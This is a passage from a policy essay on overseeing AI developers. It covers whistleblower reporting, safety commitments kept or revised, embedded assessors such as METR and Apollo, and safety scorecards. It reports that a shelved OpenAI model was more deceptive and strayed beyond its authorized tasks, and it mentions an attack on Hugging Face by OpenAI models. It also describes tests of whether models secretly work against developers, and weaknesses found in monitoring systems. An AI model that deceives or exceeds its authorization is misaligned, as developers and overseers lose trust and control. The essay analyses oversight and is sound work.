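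In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower was fired, quit under pressure or ended up with significantly different duties. Financial rewards also made a difference. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but only 14% elsewhere. In healthcare, people who report fraud against the government can receive a share of what it recovers. SB 53 offers no such reward, and many AI researchers could lose far more than their salary.

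The study starts from frauds that came to light, so it cannot show how many employees raised false alarms. Fraud is also easier to recognize than a dangerous AI model. An accountant who finds invented sales knows something is wrong, while two competent researchers can look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model is safe.

### Why the number of reports is hard to read

Grassley asked OpenAI how many employees had asked to speak to federal authorities. An answer of "none" would have been hard to interpret, because staff might have had nothing to report or might have been afraid to ask.

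The number of reports depends both on how many problems employees notice and on how willing they are to report them. Consider two invented companies:

| | Problems noticed | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| Company B | 10 | 60% | 6 |

Company B gets more reports than Company A although it has a quarter as many problems. If Company A halved its problems and built a channel that staff trusted as much as Company B's, its reports would triple from 4 to 12, and it would appear to be getting worse.

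Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied more than a million reports that employees of listed US companies had made through internal systems. They found that companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in fines and settlements. In a 2018 summary of the research, they estimated that a company whose use of its system was one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between an average company and one in the top sixth) had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and paid about 20% less in settlements over three years.

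The reports may have let managers fix problems before anyone sued. Or well-run companies may have both reporting channels that employees trust and fewer lawsuits. Either way, a regulator who treated a high number of reports as a bad sign would tend to penalize the wrong companies and would give managers a reason to discourage reporting.

But a high number of complaints can also mean that misconduct is widespread. In 2010, OCC examiners knew of 700 whistleblower complaints about abuse of sales incentives at Wells Fargo. The executive in charge of the business told them that the number was high because the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints. According to the OCC's 2017 review, the examiners did not look further into the cause. Regulators fined the bank for unauthorized accounts in 2016. The executive's explanation was plausible, but it was wrong. The examiners might have discovered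 this by reading a sample of the complaints, since so many concerned the same practice.

Counts at AI developers will be much smaller, so chance will affect them more. If a developer averages four reports a year and its staff report independently, it will get seven or more in about one year in nine, even if nothing has changed.

Starting in 2027, California's Attorney General must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed. The summary will combine and anonymize the reports, so readers may not be able to tell which developer they concern. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. An official with access to them could see whether several people had described the same fault and ask the company what it had done about it.

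## Safety commitments that AI developers broke, changed or kept

Most employee complaints stay confidential, but AI developers publish their safety commitments, so anyone can compare those commitments with what the company later did. The comparison is often difficult because companies word their commitments loosely, leave out deadlines and revise the wording later.

### How to judge a commitment

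Judging a commitment fairly requires its exact wording, date and deadline, and evidence of what the company did. In the verdicts below, a company *kept* a commitment if it did what the wording required by the deadline, and was *late* if it did so afterwards. It *changed* a commitment if it rewrote or withdrew the commitment before the deadline. It *broke* a commitment if it never did what it promised, or made doing so practically impossible.

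Some commitments depend on an event rather than a set date. Anthropic, for example, promised certain safeguards once a model reached a dangerous level of ability, and it decides whether a model has reached that level. A company in that position controls both the rule and the test that triggers it, so outsiders may struggle to tell whether it has changed a promise or broken one.

| Commitment | Made | Due | Verdict |
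|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a fifth of its secured computing power for Superalignment | July 2023 | July 2027 | Broken, on the available evidence |
| Companies at the Seoul summit: publish a safety framework | May 2024 | February 2025 | Kept by some, late for xAI |
| Google: report on the safety of major new models | July 2023 | At release | Late by 22 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Anthropic: test models every three months | September 2023 | Every three months | Late by three days, then changed |
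| Anthropic: pause training if safeguards fall behind | September 2023 | When safeguards fall behind | Changed in February 2026 |
| OpenAI: hold back models that fail its safety standards | No single date | Before release | Kept for GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Anthropic: determine whether AI has doubled the pace of progress | February 2026 | When it happens or is expected | Kept in November 2026 |

### OpenAI's computing power

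In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). This was less than the 20% figure might suggest, because "to date" fixed the amount at the 2023 level. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by then, the team was due 20 units by July 2027, an average of 5 a year. Those 5 units would be a shrinking share of the total as the company bought more chips.

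OpenAI seems to have fallen short even of that. About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team never received the promised computing power. When OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, the pledge still had more than three years to run, and the company could in principle have used the rest of the computing power for similar research elsewhere. Without OpenAI's allocation records, the conclusion that it fell short depends on anonymous sources and Jan Leike's public complaint.

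The pledge had no yearly milestones, so outsiders had nothing to check before 2027. Someone with access to the records could have seen the shortfall within a few months.

### The frameworks promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, according to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). That summit took place in France in February 2025. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that the number of signatories later grew to 20.

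This promise was unusually easy to check because it had a deadline and required a published framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published theirs before the Seoul summit, so keeping it took them little extra work. Elon Musk's xAI had published only a draft by the French summit. It promised a final version within three months and took about six.

A second promise in the same text matters more and is much harder to check. Each company said it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as the UK government put it, if it could not keep severe risks below its thresholds. The companies set those thresholds themselves, with advice from governments where appropriate, so a company could publish its framework on time and still set the thresholds too high to ever stop a model.

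### Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available to the public on March 25, 2025, without a model card, the document that explains how a company tested a model and what risks it found. Two weeks later, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described this as an apparent violation of promises to the US government and at international summits. Google published a six-page card on April 16. An AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome", according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025).

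The dispute is partly about what counts as a release. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google still called the model a "preview" and said it would publish a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available. It is fairer to call Google late than early, because the public could already use the model and the "preview" label did not change what people could do with it. Google was early only if "release" means general availability.

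In Seoul, the companies also promised to explain what part, if any, outsiders such as governments played in assessing their models. According to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, the first version of the card did not mention external testing. On April 28 Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them. PauseAI campaigns against the current pace of AI development, so it may read the promises strictly, but its dates are easy to verify. Google has since said that it gave the model to the UK's AI Security Institute only after the release.

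In August a group of British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust", according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). The delay caused no known harm, but a missing report is still a useful signal because anyone can notice it on the day of the release and ask for an explanation.

### The White House commitments

Seven companies made eight promises to the White House in July 2023, covering safety tests, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) breaks the promises down into a detailed scoring guide and grades all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed.

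OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, while the average company scored a little over half. Scores were lowest on the promise to secure model weights, the files that make up a trained model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero.

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, not that they found poor security. A company may protect its weights well and have good reason not to describe how. The study therefore measures disclosure better than it measures conduct, and an examiner with access to the companies could reach quite different scores.

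The wording of the promises also limits what a low score proves. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so a company whose models never reached that level arguably had no obligations under it. The text set no deadline, and the promises were to last until regulation covered the same issues.

### Anthropic's changing policy

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. Anthropic logs each version and the reasons for the changes, which makes these revisions easier to study than most.

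| Version | In force from | Main change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three | Looser |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and two for AI research instead of one | Mostly stricter |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers several kinds of insider | Looser |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No commitment to pause; new public safety goals and risk reports | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure |
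| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research, and a statement that Anthropic may still pause | Little change |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | More say over outside reviews for a trust that helps oversee the company | Stricter |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |

Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still in force in early December.

Anthropic's 2024 revision of its policy is the best example of a developer learning honestly from its mistakes. The company reviewed its own record and reported that it had finished its latest tests three days late. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and that one set was not designed to provide the safety margin the policy required. It then doubled the interval between tests, arguing that rushing made them worse. The delay was tiny,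 and outsiders would probably never have found it. A bank examiner would give managers credit for reporting such a lapse themselves.

The timing of version 2.2 looks worse. Anthropic's stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats they had to protect against. From May 14, 2025, they excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. Eight days later, Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time, to its Claude Opus 4 model. The chance of a revision landing in those eight days would have been about 4% if the three revisions up to then had fallen on random days, but a company about to apply a standard has good reason to reread it and may discover only then that it cannot meet part of it. Anthropic called the change minor, though it narrowed the required protection against the people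 best placed to steal a model.

#### The commitment to pause

Anthropic wrote in its original policy that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy required matching safeguards for each level of dangerous ability and backed up those requirements with the promise to pause.

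Anthropic confirmed that version 3.0 removed its commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" when they outgrew its safeguards, Firstpost reported. The company cited stronger competition and the lack of effective regulation. In place of the commitment, it added a roadmap of dated safety goals and regular reports that estimate the risk from its models. Anthropic (2026) said these measures would make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

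Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had judged that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to argue in detail that it had addressed the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a report on that risk anyway. So the old policy had not clearly required a pause when Anthropic dropped the commitment, but the company's models were getting close to some of the policy's thresholds.

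In Seoul, Anthropic promised to stop if it could not control severe risks, with no exception for competition. The Seoul text did allow companies' approaches to evolve with the science, so Anthropic could argue that version 3.0 is such a change, though competition and weak regulation are not scientific findings.

The new goals have a mixed record as constraints. In one demanding and fairly specific goal, Anthropic promised to build, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that was at least as good as its public bounty program. It finished in October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Another goal was only to launch several ambitious research projects, which the company could do even if the projects achieved nothing. Neither goal would force Anthropic to hold back a profitable model.

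### Commitments that held under pressure

OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters (2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

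OpenAI made a real sacrifice by giving up a planned product in a close race, and it acted before the release could harm the public. The sacrifice was limited, though, because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Outsiders also can't check how strictly OpenAI applied its standard without seeing both the standard and the test results. If OpenAI set the pass mark after seeing the results, the decision was still cautious, but it is weaker evidence that a rule constrained the company.

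Anthropic's case concerned a threshold for AI research that is met when AI doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, it published an assessment that its newest model did not meet the threshold by itself. The next day, and days after the outside evaluator METR published its own estimate of the speed-up, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this declaration on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that the assessment and the declaration can both be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

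Anthropic could easily have waited for firmer evidence before declaring that the threshold had been met, so the declaration counts in its favor. But it is a weaker test of restraint because, since version 3.0 of the safety policy, meeting the threshold no longer commits Anthropic to pausing, which makes it easier to admit. Anthropic also made the statement in a filing to sell shares, where misleading investors can lead to lawsuits, so securities law may explain its candor as well as the safety policy does.

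Less than three weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. No rule required the delay, and StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident had prompted it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the company's first filing a month earlier that Anthropic would not slow down on its own.

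Readers of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished one large training run and been planning to spend the next few weeks refining the result anyway. An examiner could check this by comparing the training schedule drawn up before the announcement with records of how the chips were used afterwards. Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

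### Does a promise that can change still constrain anyone?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, defended the changes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression.

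There are good reasons to let developers revise their safety commitments. Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023 with little experience of testing for catastrophic risks, and some of its requirements proved impractical. If critics treat every change as a betrayal, companies will write promises too vague to break. A pause by one developer might also achieve little if less careful rivals carry on. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

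Lifland (2026) disagrees with Amodei in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and wants research paused as soon as possible to allow time for an international agreement. Someone can agree with Amodei and still think Anthropic should not have promised a pause it was unwilling to carry out.

Critics of the rewrite argue that a promise matters only when the company would prefer to do something else. Suppose a developer faces ten decisions covered by a promise. In eight it would have been cautious anyway, and in the other two it rewrites the promise before acting. A count of kept promises would give this developer a perfect score because it never broke a commitment that was in force, even though the promise did not change any of its decisions.

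One critic, replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled that Anthropic employees had talked about revising the policy as they learned more, but never about following it only if rivals did the same. The critic called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

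"Changed" is still the more accurate label, since there is no clear evidence that the duty to pause had been triggered. But the critics are right that the promise no longer constrains Anthropic, even though the company has since delayed a model by choice. Anthropic learned from its tests that three months was too short an interval, whereas the reasons it gave for dropping the pause, competition and weak regulation, are unrelated to whether its safeguards work. They concern the disadvantages of keeping the promise, which Anthropic had foreseen when it wrote the original policy.

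Amodei's essay contains what looks like a replacement commitment. He writes that "we would stop" if Anthropic no longer believed that it could build AI safely. The commitment has no deadline and doesn't specify what evidence would change Anthropic's mind, so nobody could ever show that the company had broken it.

California's SB 53 gives large developers a reason to change their promises openly instead of breaking them. It requires them to follow their published frameworks but lets them change a framework if they publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. A company can therefore lawfully skip a test if it first removes the test from its framework and explains why.

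Bank examiners face this problem too. Silicon Valley Bank's new assumption about deposits was suspicious because it came just when the bank's risk limit required action and left the actual risk unchanged, though managers might have defended it as a better estimate.

The dates of internal drafts are probably the most useful evidence of whether an AI developer changed a commitment because it had learned something or because it wanted to avoid the commitment. Karnofsky wrote that he had pushed for the rewrite for about a year. Drafts from early 2025 would show that the idea came well before Anthropic had trouble ruling out that its models had crossed its research threshold. If the first serious draft followed a worrying test result, the case that Anthropic was acting on what it had learned would be much weaker.

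A company that is learning should sometimes find that a rule was too lax and tighten it at its own expense. Anthropic has tightened its rules on disclosure and outside review, but it loosened its commitment to pause, which was the one most likely to cost it revenue. An examiner could also ask who approved a change and whether that person had the power to refuse. Version 3.2 gave the trust that helps oversee Anthropic more influence over outside reviews, but Mowshowitz reads the company's filing as letting its founders and employees together overrule the trust.

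The clearest evidence would come from a decision in which following the new rule put the company at a disadvantage. If Anthropic concluded in a risk report that a model was too dangerous to release, and a rival was about to release a similar one, outsiders could see whether the report changed what Anthropic did.

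## Outside assessors and public scorecards of AI developers

Until 2026, outsiders checking an AI developer's safety claims mostly tested its models remotely or read what it had published. Some now work inside the companies as embedded assessors, under agreements with the developers that give them continuing access. They are the closest equivalent to bank examiners for AI developers, although they mainly study models and have no legal powers. Other organizations score developers from outside and focus more on governance, but they rely heavily on what the companies disclose.

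### METR at Anthropic

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or see the relevant infrastructure data directly.

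In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, in a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Sam Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR had begun to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees got company equipment and desks. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to redact some sensitive information. METR is allowed to tell readers when Anthropic has required redactions and whether METR's findings depend on the redacted material. Anthropic is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture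 on narrower terms.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and covered four organizations, each with a separate topic. The details below come from the assessors and from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice |
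| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and later its monitoring system |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the program as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* agrees about Transluce's own part, stating that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, can use a handful of models and read selected tests and records. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI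 refused.

Transluce controls the text of its report, though OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of confidential information. It may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That is a serious gap, because the employees who spoke to Axios in November were most worried about unreleased models. The complete findings will still go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release.

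According to Mowshowitz, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This condition matters especially for judging management, because much of what bank examiners learn about a bank's managers starts with such conversations. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a manager dismissed a safety objection, but there is no written record and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions.

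Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay makes sense for an exploitable security hole, but less so for a finding that managers ignored a warning.

The OpenAI pilots have fixed terms. Transluce's lasts six weeks from early December, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce and OpenAI plan to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Anthropic intends its arrangement with METR to continue, but Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has there.

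### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company estimates the danger from its own models. METR (2026) published its review of the February report in May. In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August report's claims about misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the August report's section on the danger that AI speeds up AI research.

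| Anthropic's conclusion | Did METR agree? | METR's view of the case for it |
|---|---|---|
| February: very low risk from AI that automates research | Yes, because of later evidence | Inadequate |
| August: low risk from misaligned models | Yes, as a best guess | "Far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" |
| August: low risk from AI that automates research | Yes | Models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold |

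METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion each time but found fault with the reasoning or the evidence. On misalignment, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic's position is much like that of a bank with sound finances and a poor management rating, because the current danger is modest but the company might not notice if it grew.

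The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, before the new access began, and Anthropic could still veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change any conclusions.

#### How fast research is speeding up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much deeper access. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

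METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate from its main measure, which combines scores on many tests, was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate was 1.4. This could mean Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, or that its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals'.

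The uncertainty matters because Anthropic's threshold is also a doubling, and it counts only the acceleration that AI causes. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled and that guess is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. This estimate is so uncertain and so close to the threshold that two honest analysts could disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed it.

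Anthropic's public report in August did not convey how close AI was to doubling the speed of research. It said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

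The public sentence was defensible, since Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the public version left out that the company might already be past its own warning line, which readers needed to know. Only someone who could compare both versions would have caught the omission.

Readers of METR's assessment also have to take much of its reasoning on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it listed what it had to leave out, so readers know roughly how much evidence is missing.

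### Which findings are about management

The estimate of research speed is a finding about technology and would be much the same under better or worse managers. So would the judgment that current models are too limited to cause a catastrophe. Other findings resemble what examiners record when they rate a bank's management:

- Anthropic's February report counted one employee's missing survey answer as a "no". The sample was small, so the error made the evidence look firmer than it was.
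- The August report gave the public a more confident account of research speed than the private one.
- Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.
- METR found new weaknesses in monitoring at Anthropic in March and, with Redwood Research, at OpenAI in October.

None of these faults is as serious as those at Silicon Valley Bank, and some companies would have disclosed less. Anthropic revealed in August that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought better of the company for reporting so many mistakes, provided it was not hiding worse ones, but an examiner would still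 ask why it took so long to notice the gap.

The current assessments of Anthropic and OpenAI cover some of the companies' controls but little of how they make decisions. METR did not set out to judge Anthropic's managers, and none of OpenAI's four assessors is assigned to judge OpenAI's. Nor are the assessors assigned to find out whether directors receive accurate reports, whether the head of safety can stop a launch, or why senior safety staff keep leaving. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, controls and norms as on the model.

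### Assessors compared with bank examiners

| | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | All records and employees, by law | Employee-like, by agreement | Selected models and records, by agreement |
| Who pays | Their agency, partly from fees banks must pay | No payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but free use of its models | No payment from OpenAI, which covers computing costs |
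| What the public sees | Normally nothing | METR's reports, with redactions | A report on released models, with redactions |
| Power to compel a remedy | The agency can issue orders and restrict the bank | None | None, but it can take concerns to the safety committee |

Outside assessors publish their findings, but these have no legal force, unlike the secret findings of bank examiners. Publicity can still influence developers. Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic declared that it had met its research threshold, although the company may have been about to do so anyway.

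Gyges doubts that METR is independent enough to check Anthropic. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. Bank examiners can also grow close to the people they inspect, but their agency can send someone else, and the bank cannot end the examination.

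METR depends on AI developers for access but not for money. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its need for access could discourage it from publishing findings that embarrass a company, but its record so far suggests otherwise, since it criticized Anthropic's reasoning in a review that Anthropic could have vetoed. Concluding that a profitable model is too dangerous to release would be a harder test of its independence.

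Assessors also have far less time than bank examiners. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks put in roughly 1,100 hours, while examiners spent 24,719 hours on Silicon Valley Bank in 2022. If all six METR employees worked at Anthropic full time for a year, they would work about 12,000 hours, half the examiners' total, and Anthropic's technology is more complex than the bank's.

Assessors of AI developers also lack an agreed standard, whereas a bank examiner can compare what managers do with written definitions of a 2 and a 3. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI developers is premature because the companies do not yet make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify. This objection applies more strongly to auditing the safety of models than to auditing management, since records can already establish facts such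 as whether a safety review took place before a launch.

Charnock and colleagues propose giving findings more weight by having developers name a senior employee who must answer them, having assessors report publicly at least quarterly, and sending serious unresolved concerns to the board and eventually to a government body. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the whole practice "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in decisions. The warning is justified, since examiners at Silicon Valley Bank had far more power and still did not get the faults fixed in time.

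Illinois goes beyond voluntary access. Its SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's safety rules, Charnock and colleagues note. Each developer chooses its own auditor.

### Scorecards made from outside

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts gives companies letter grades. One of the index's six areas is governance and accountability, where the panel considers a company's legal structure, its whistleblowing policy and how it has treated people who raised concerns. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores companies' risk management as a percentage. For risk governance, one of its four areas, it looks for clear decision-makers, people whose job is to challenge them, internal audit, board oversight and a culture that takes risk seriously.

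Both organizations published scores in July 2025:

| Company | AI Safety Index | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 20% |
| Meta | D | 22% |
| xAI | D | 18% |

The index also gave an F to two Chinese developers, Zhipu and DeepSeek. In its December 2025 edition, OpenAI rose to a C+, the same grade as Anthropic, and Google DeepMind rose to a C.

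The two scorecards agree on the top two companies but differ on whether Google DeepMind or Meta does better. Some disagreement is natural because they measure different things. For the same reason, a supervisor would need to decide what a management rating is for before adopting either scorecard as one.

SaferAI relies mainly on companies' published safety frameworks, so a developer can raise its score by writing a better document. The Future of Life Institute also sends companies a survey. OpenAI said in its answers, published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), that METR, Apollo Research and others received early versions of its o3 model for testing. Such answers add detail but are still the company's own account. Neither organization can interview staff freely or read board minutes, so a company with strong private controls could score badly, as it could in the study of the White House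 commitments.

Published evidence can still reveal something about management. According to the index, OpenAI was the only company that had published its full whistleblowing policy as of July 2025, and it had done so after journalists exposed its exit agreements. The policy earned OpenAI credit for transparency, but the history behind it was a warning sign that a scorecard based only on the document would have missed.

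#### Do the scores predict anything?

Nobody appears to have tested either scorecard against later events, the way economists have tested CAMELS ratings against bank failures. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face allows a crude check, because it came from models belonging to OpenAI, which had placed second on both scorecards a year earlier. One incident is weak evidence, though, and OpenAI may simply have been running more capable agents than the companies ranked below it.

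The small number of companies makes it very hard to test properly whether low rankings predict serious accidents. The July 2025 index covered seven. If one of them later had a serious accident, even a random ranking would have had a one-in-seven chance, about 14%, of placing that company last. Statisticians usually want a chance below 5% before they trust a result, so it would take at least two correct predictions to be convincing.

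Disclosure also distorts the comparison, because a developer that publishes detailed risk reports earns a higher score and reveals more of its failures. Anthropic's eleven-month gap is public because Anthropic reported it. A researcher who compared scores with known failures could wrongly conclude that better governance leads to more accidents. A fair test would need to use events that become public whether or not the company cooperates, such as attacks on other companies.

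### What the EU's code asks of managers

The most detailed official standard for managing an AI developer is in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The code asks each company to assign four responsibilities for severe risks: overseeing how the company manages them, managing them day to day, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving independent assurance that it is adequate. A board committee might provide the oversight, and an internal auditor might provide the assurance. The executive in charge of support and monitoring should not also run research or product development. If OpenAI's head of safety systems holds this role, her position under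 a research leader fits poorly with that separation, though OpenAI could comply by giving the role to someone else.

Companies must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power. This rule covers problems like the apparent shortage of computing power for OpenAI's Superalignment team.

The code lists signs of a healthy risk culture. Leaders explain the safety framework to staff, and employees can challenge decisions about risk. Pay and promotion do not reward excessive risk-taking, and the people who assess risks are independent enough to be unbiased. Staff use the internal reporting channels, and managers act on the reports. The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and does not retaliate against those who speak up. Anonymous surveys show that employees feel comfortable raising concerns.

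The surveys are especially useful because they help show whether a low number of reports means there are few problems or that staff are afraid to report them. A company could still choose questions that make it look good, so an outsider would need to see the wording and response rate as well as the results.

The code requires independent external evaluators to test models, as Charnock and colleagues note, but does not require an outsider to inspect the company's risk culture. Companies describe their arrangements to the EU's AI Office, which can request documents and seek fines under the AI Act, while the public sees much less. A developer could therefore satisfy the AI Office with its written description while its safety staff were losing influence, unless officials asked for the survey results and spoke to the people who took the survey.

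## Turning governance signals into supervisory action

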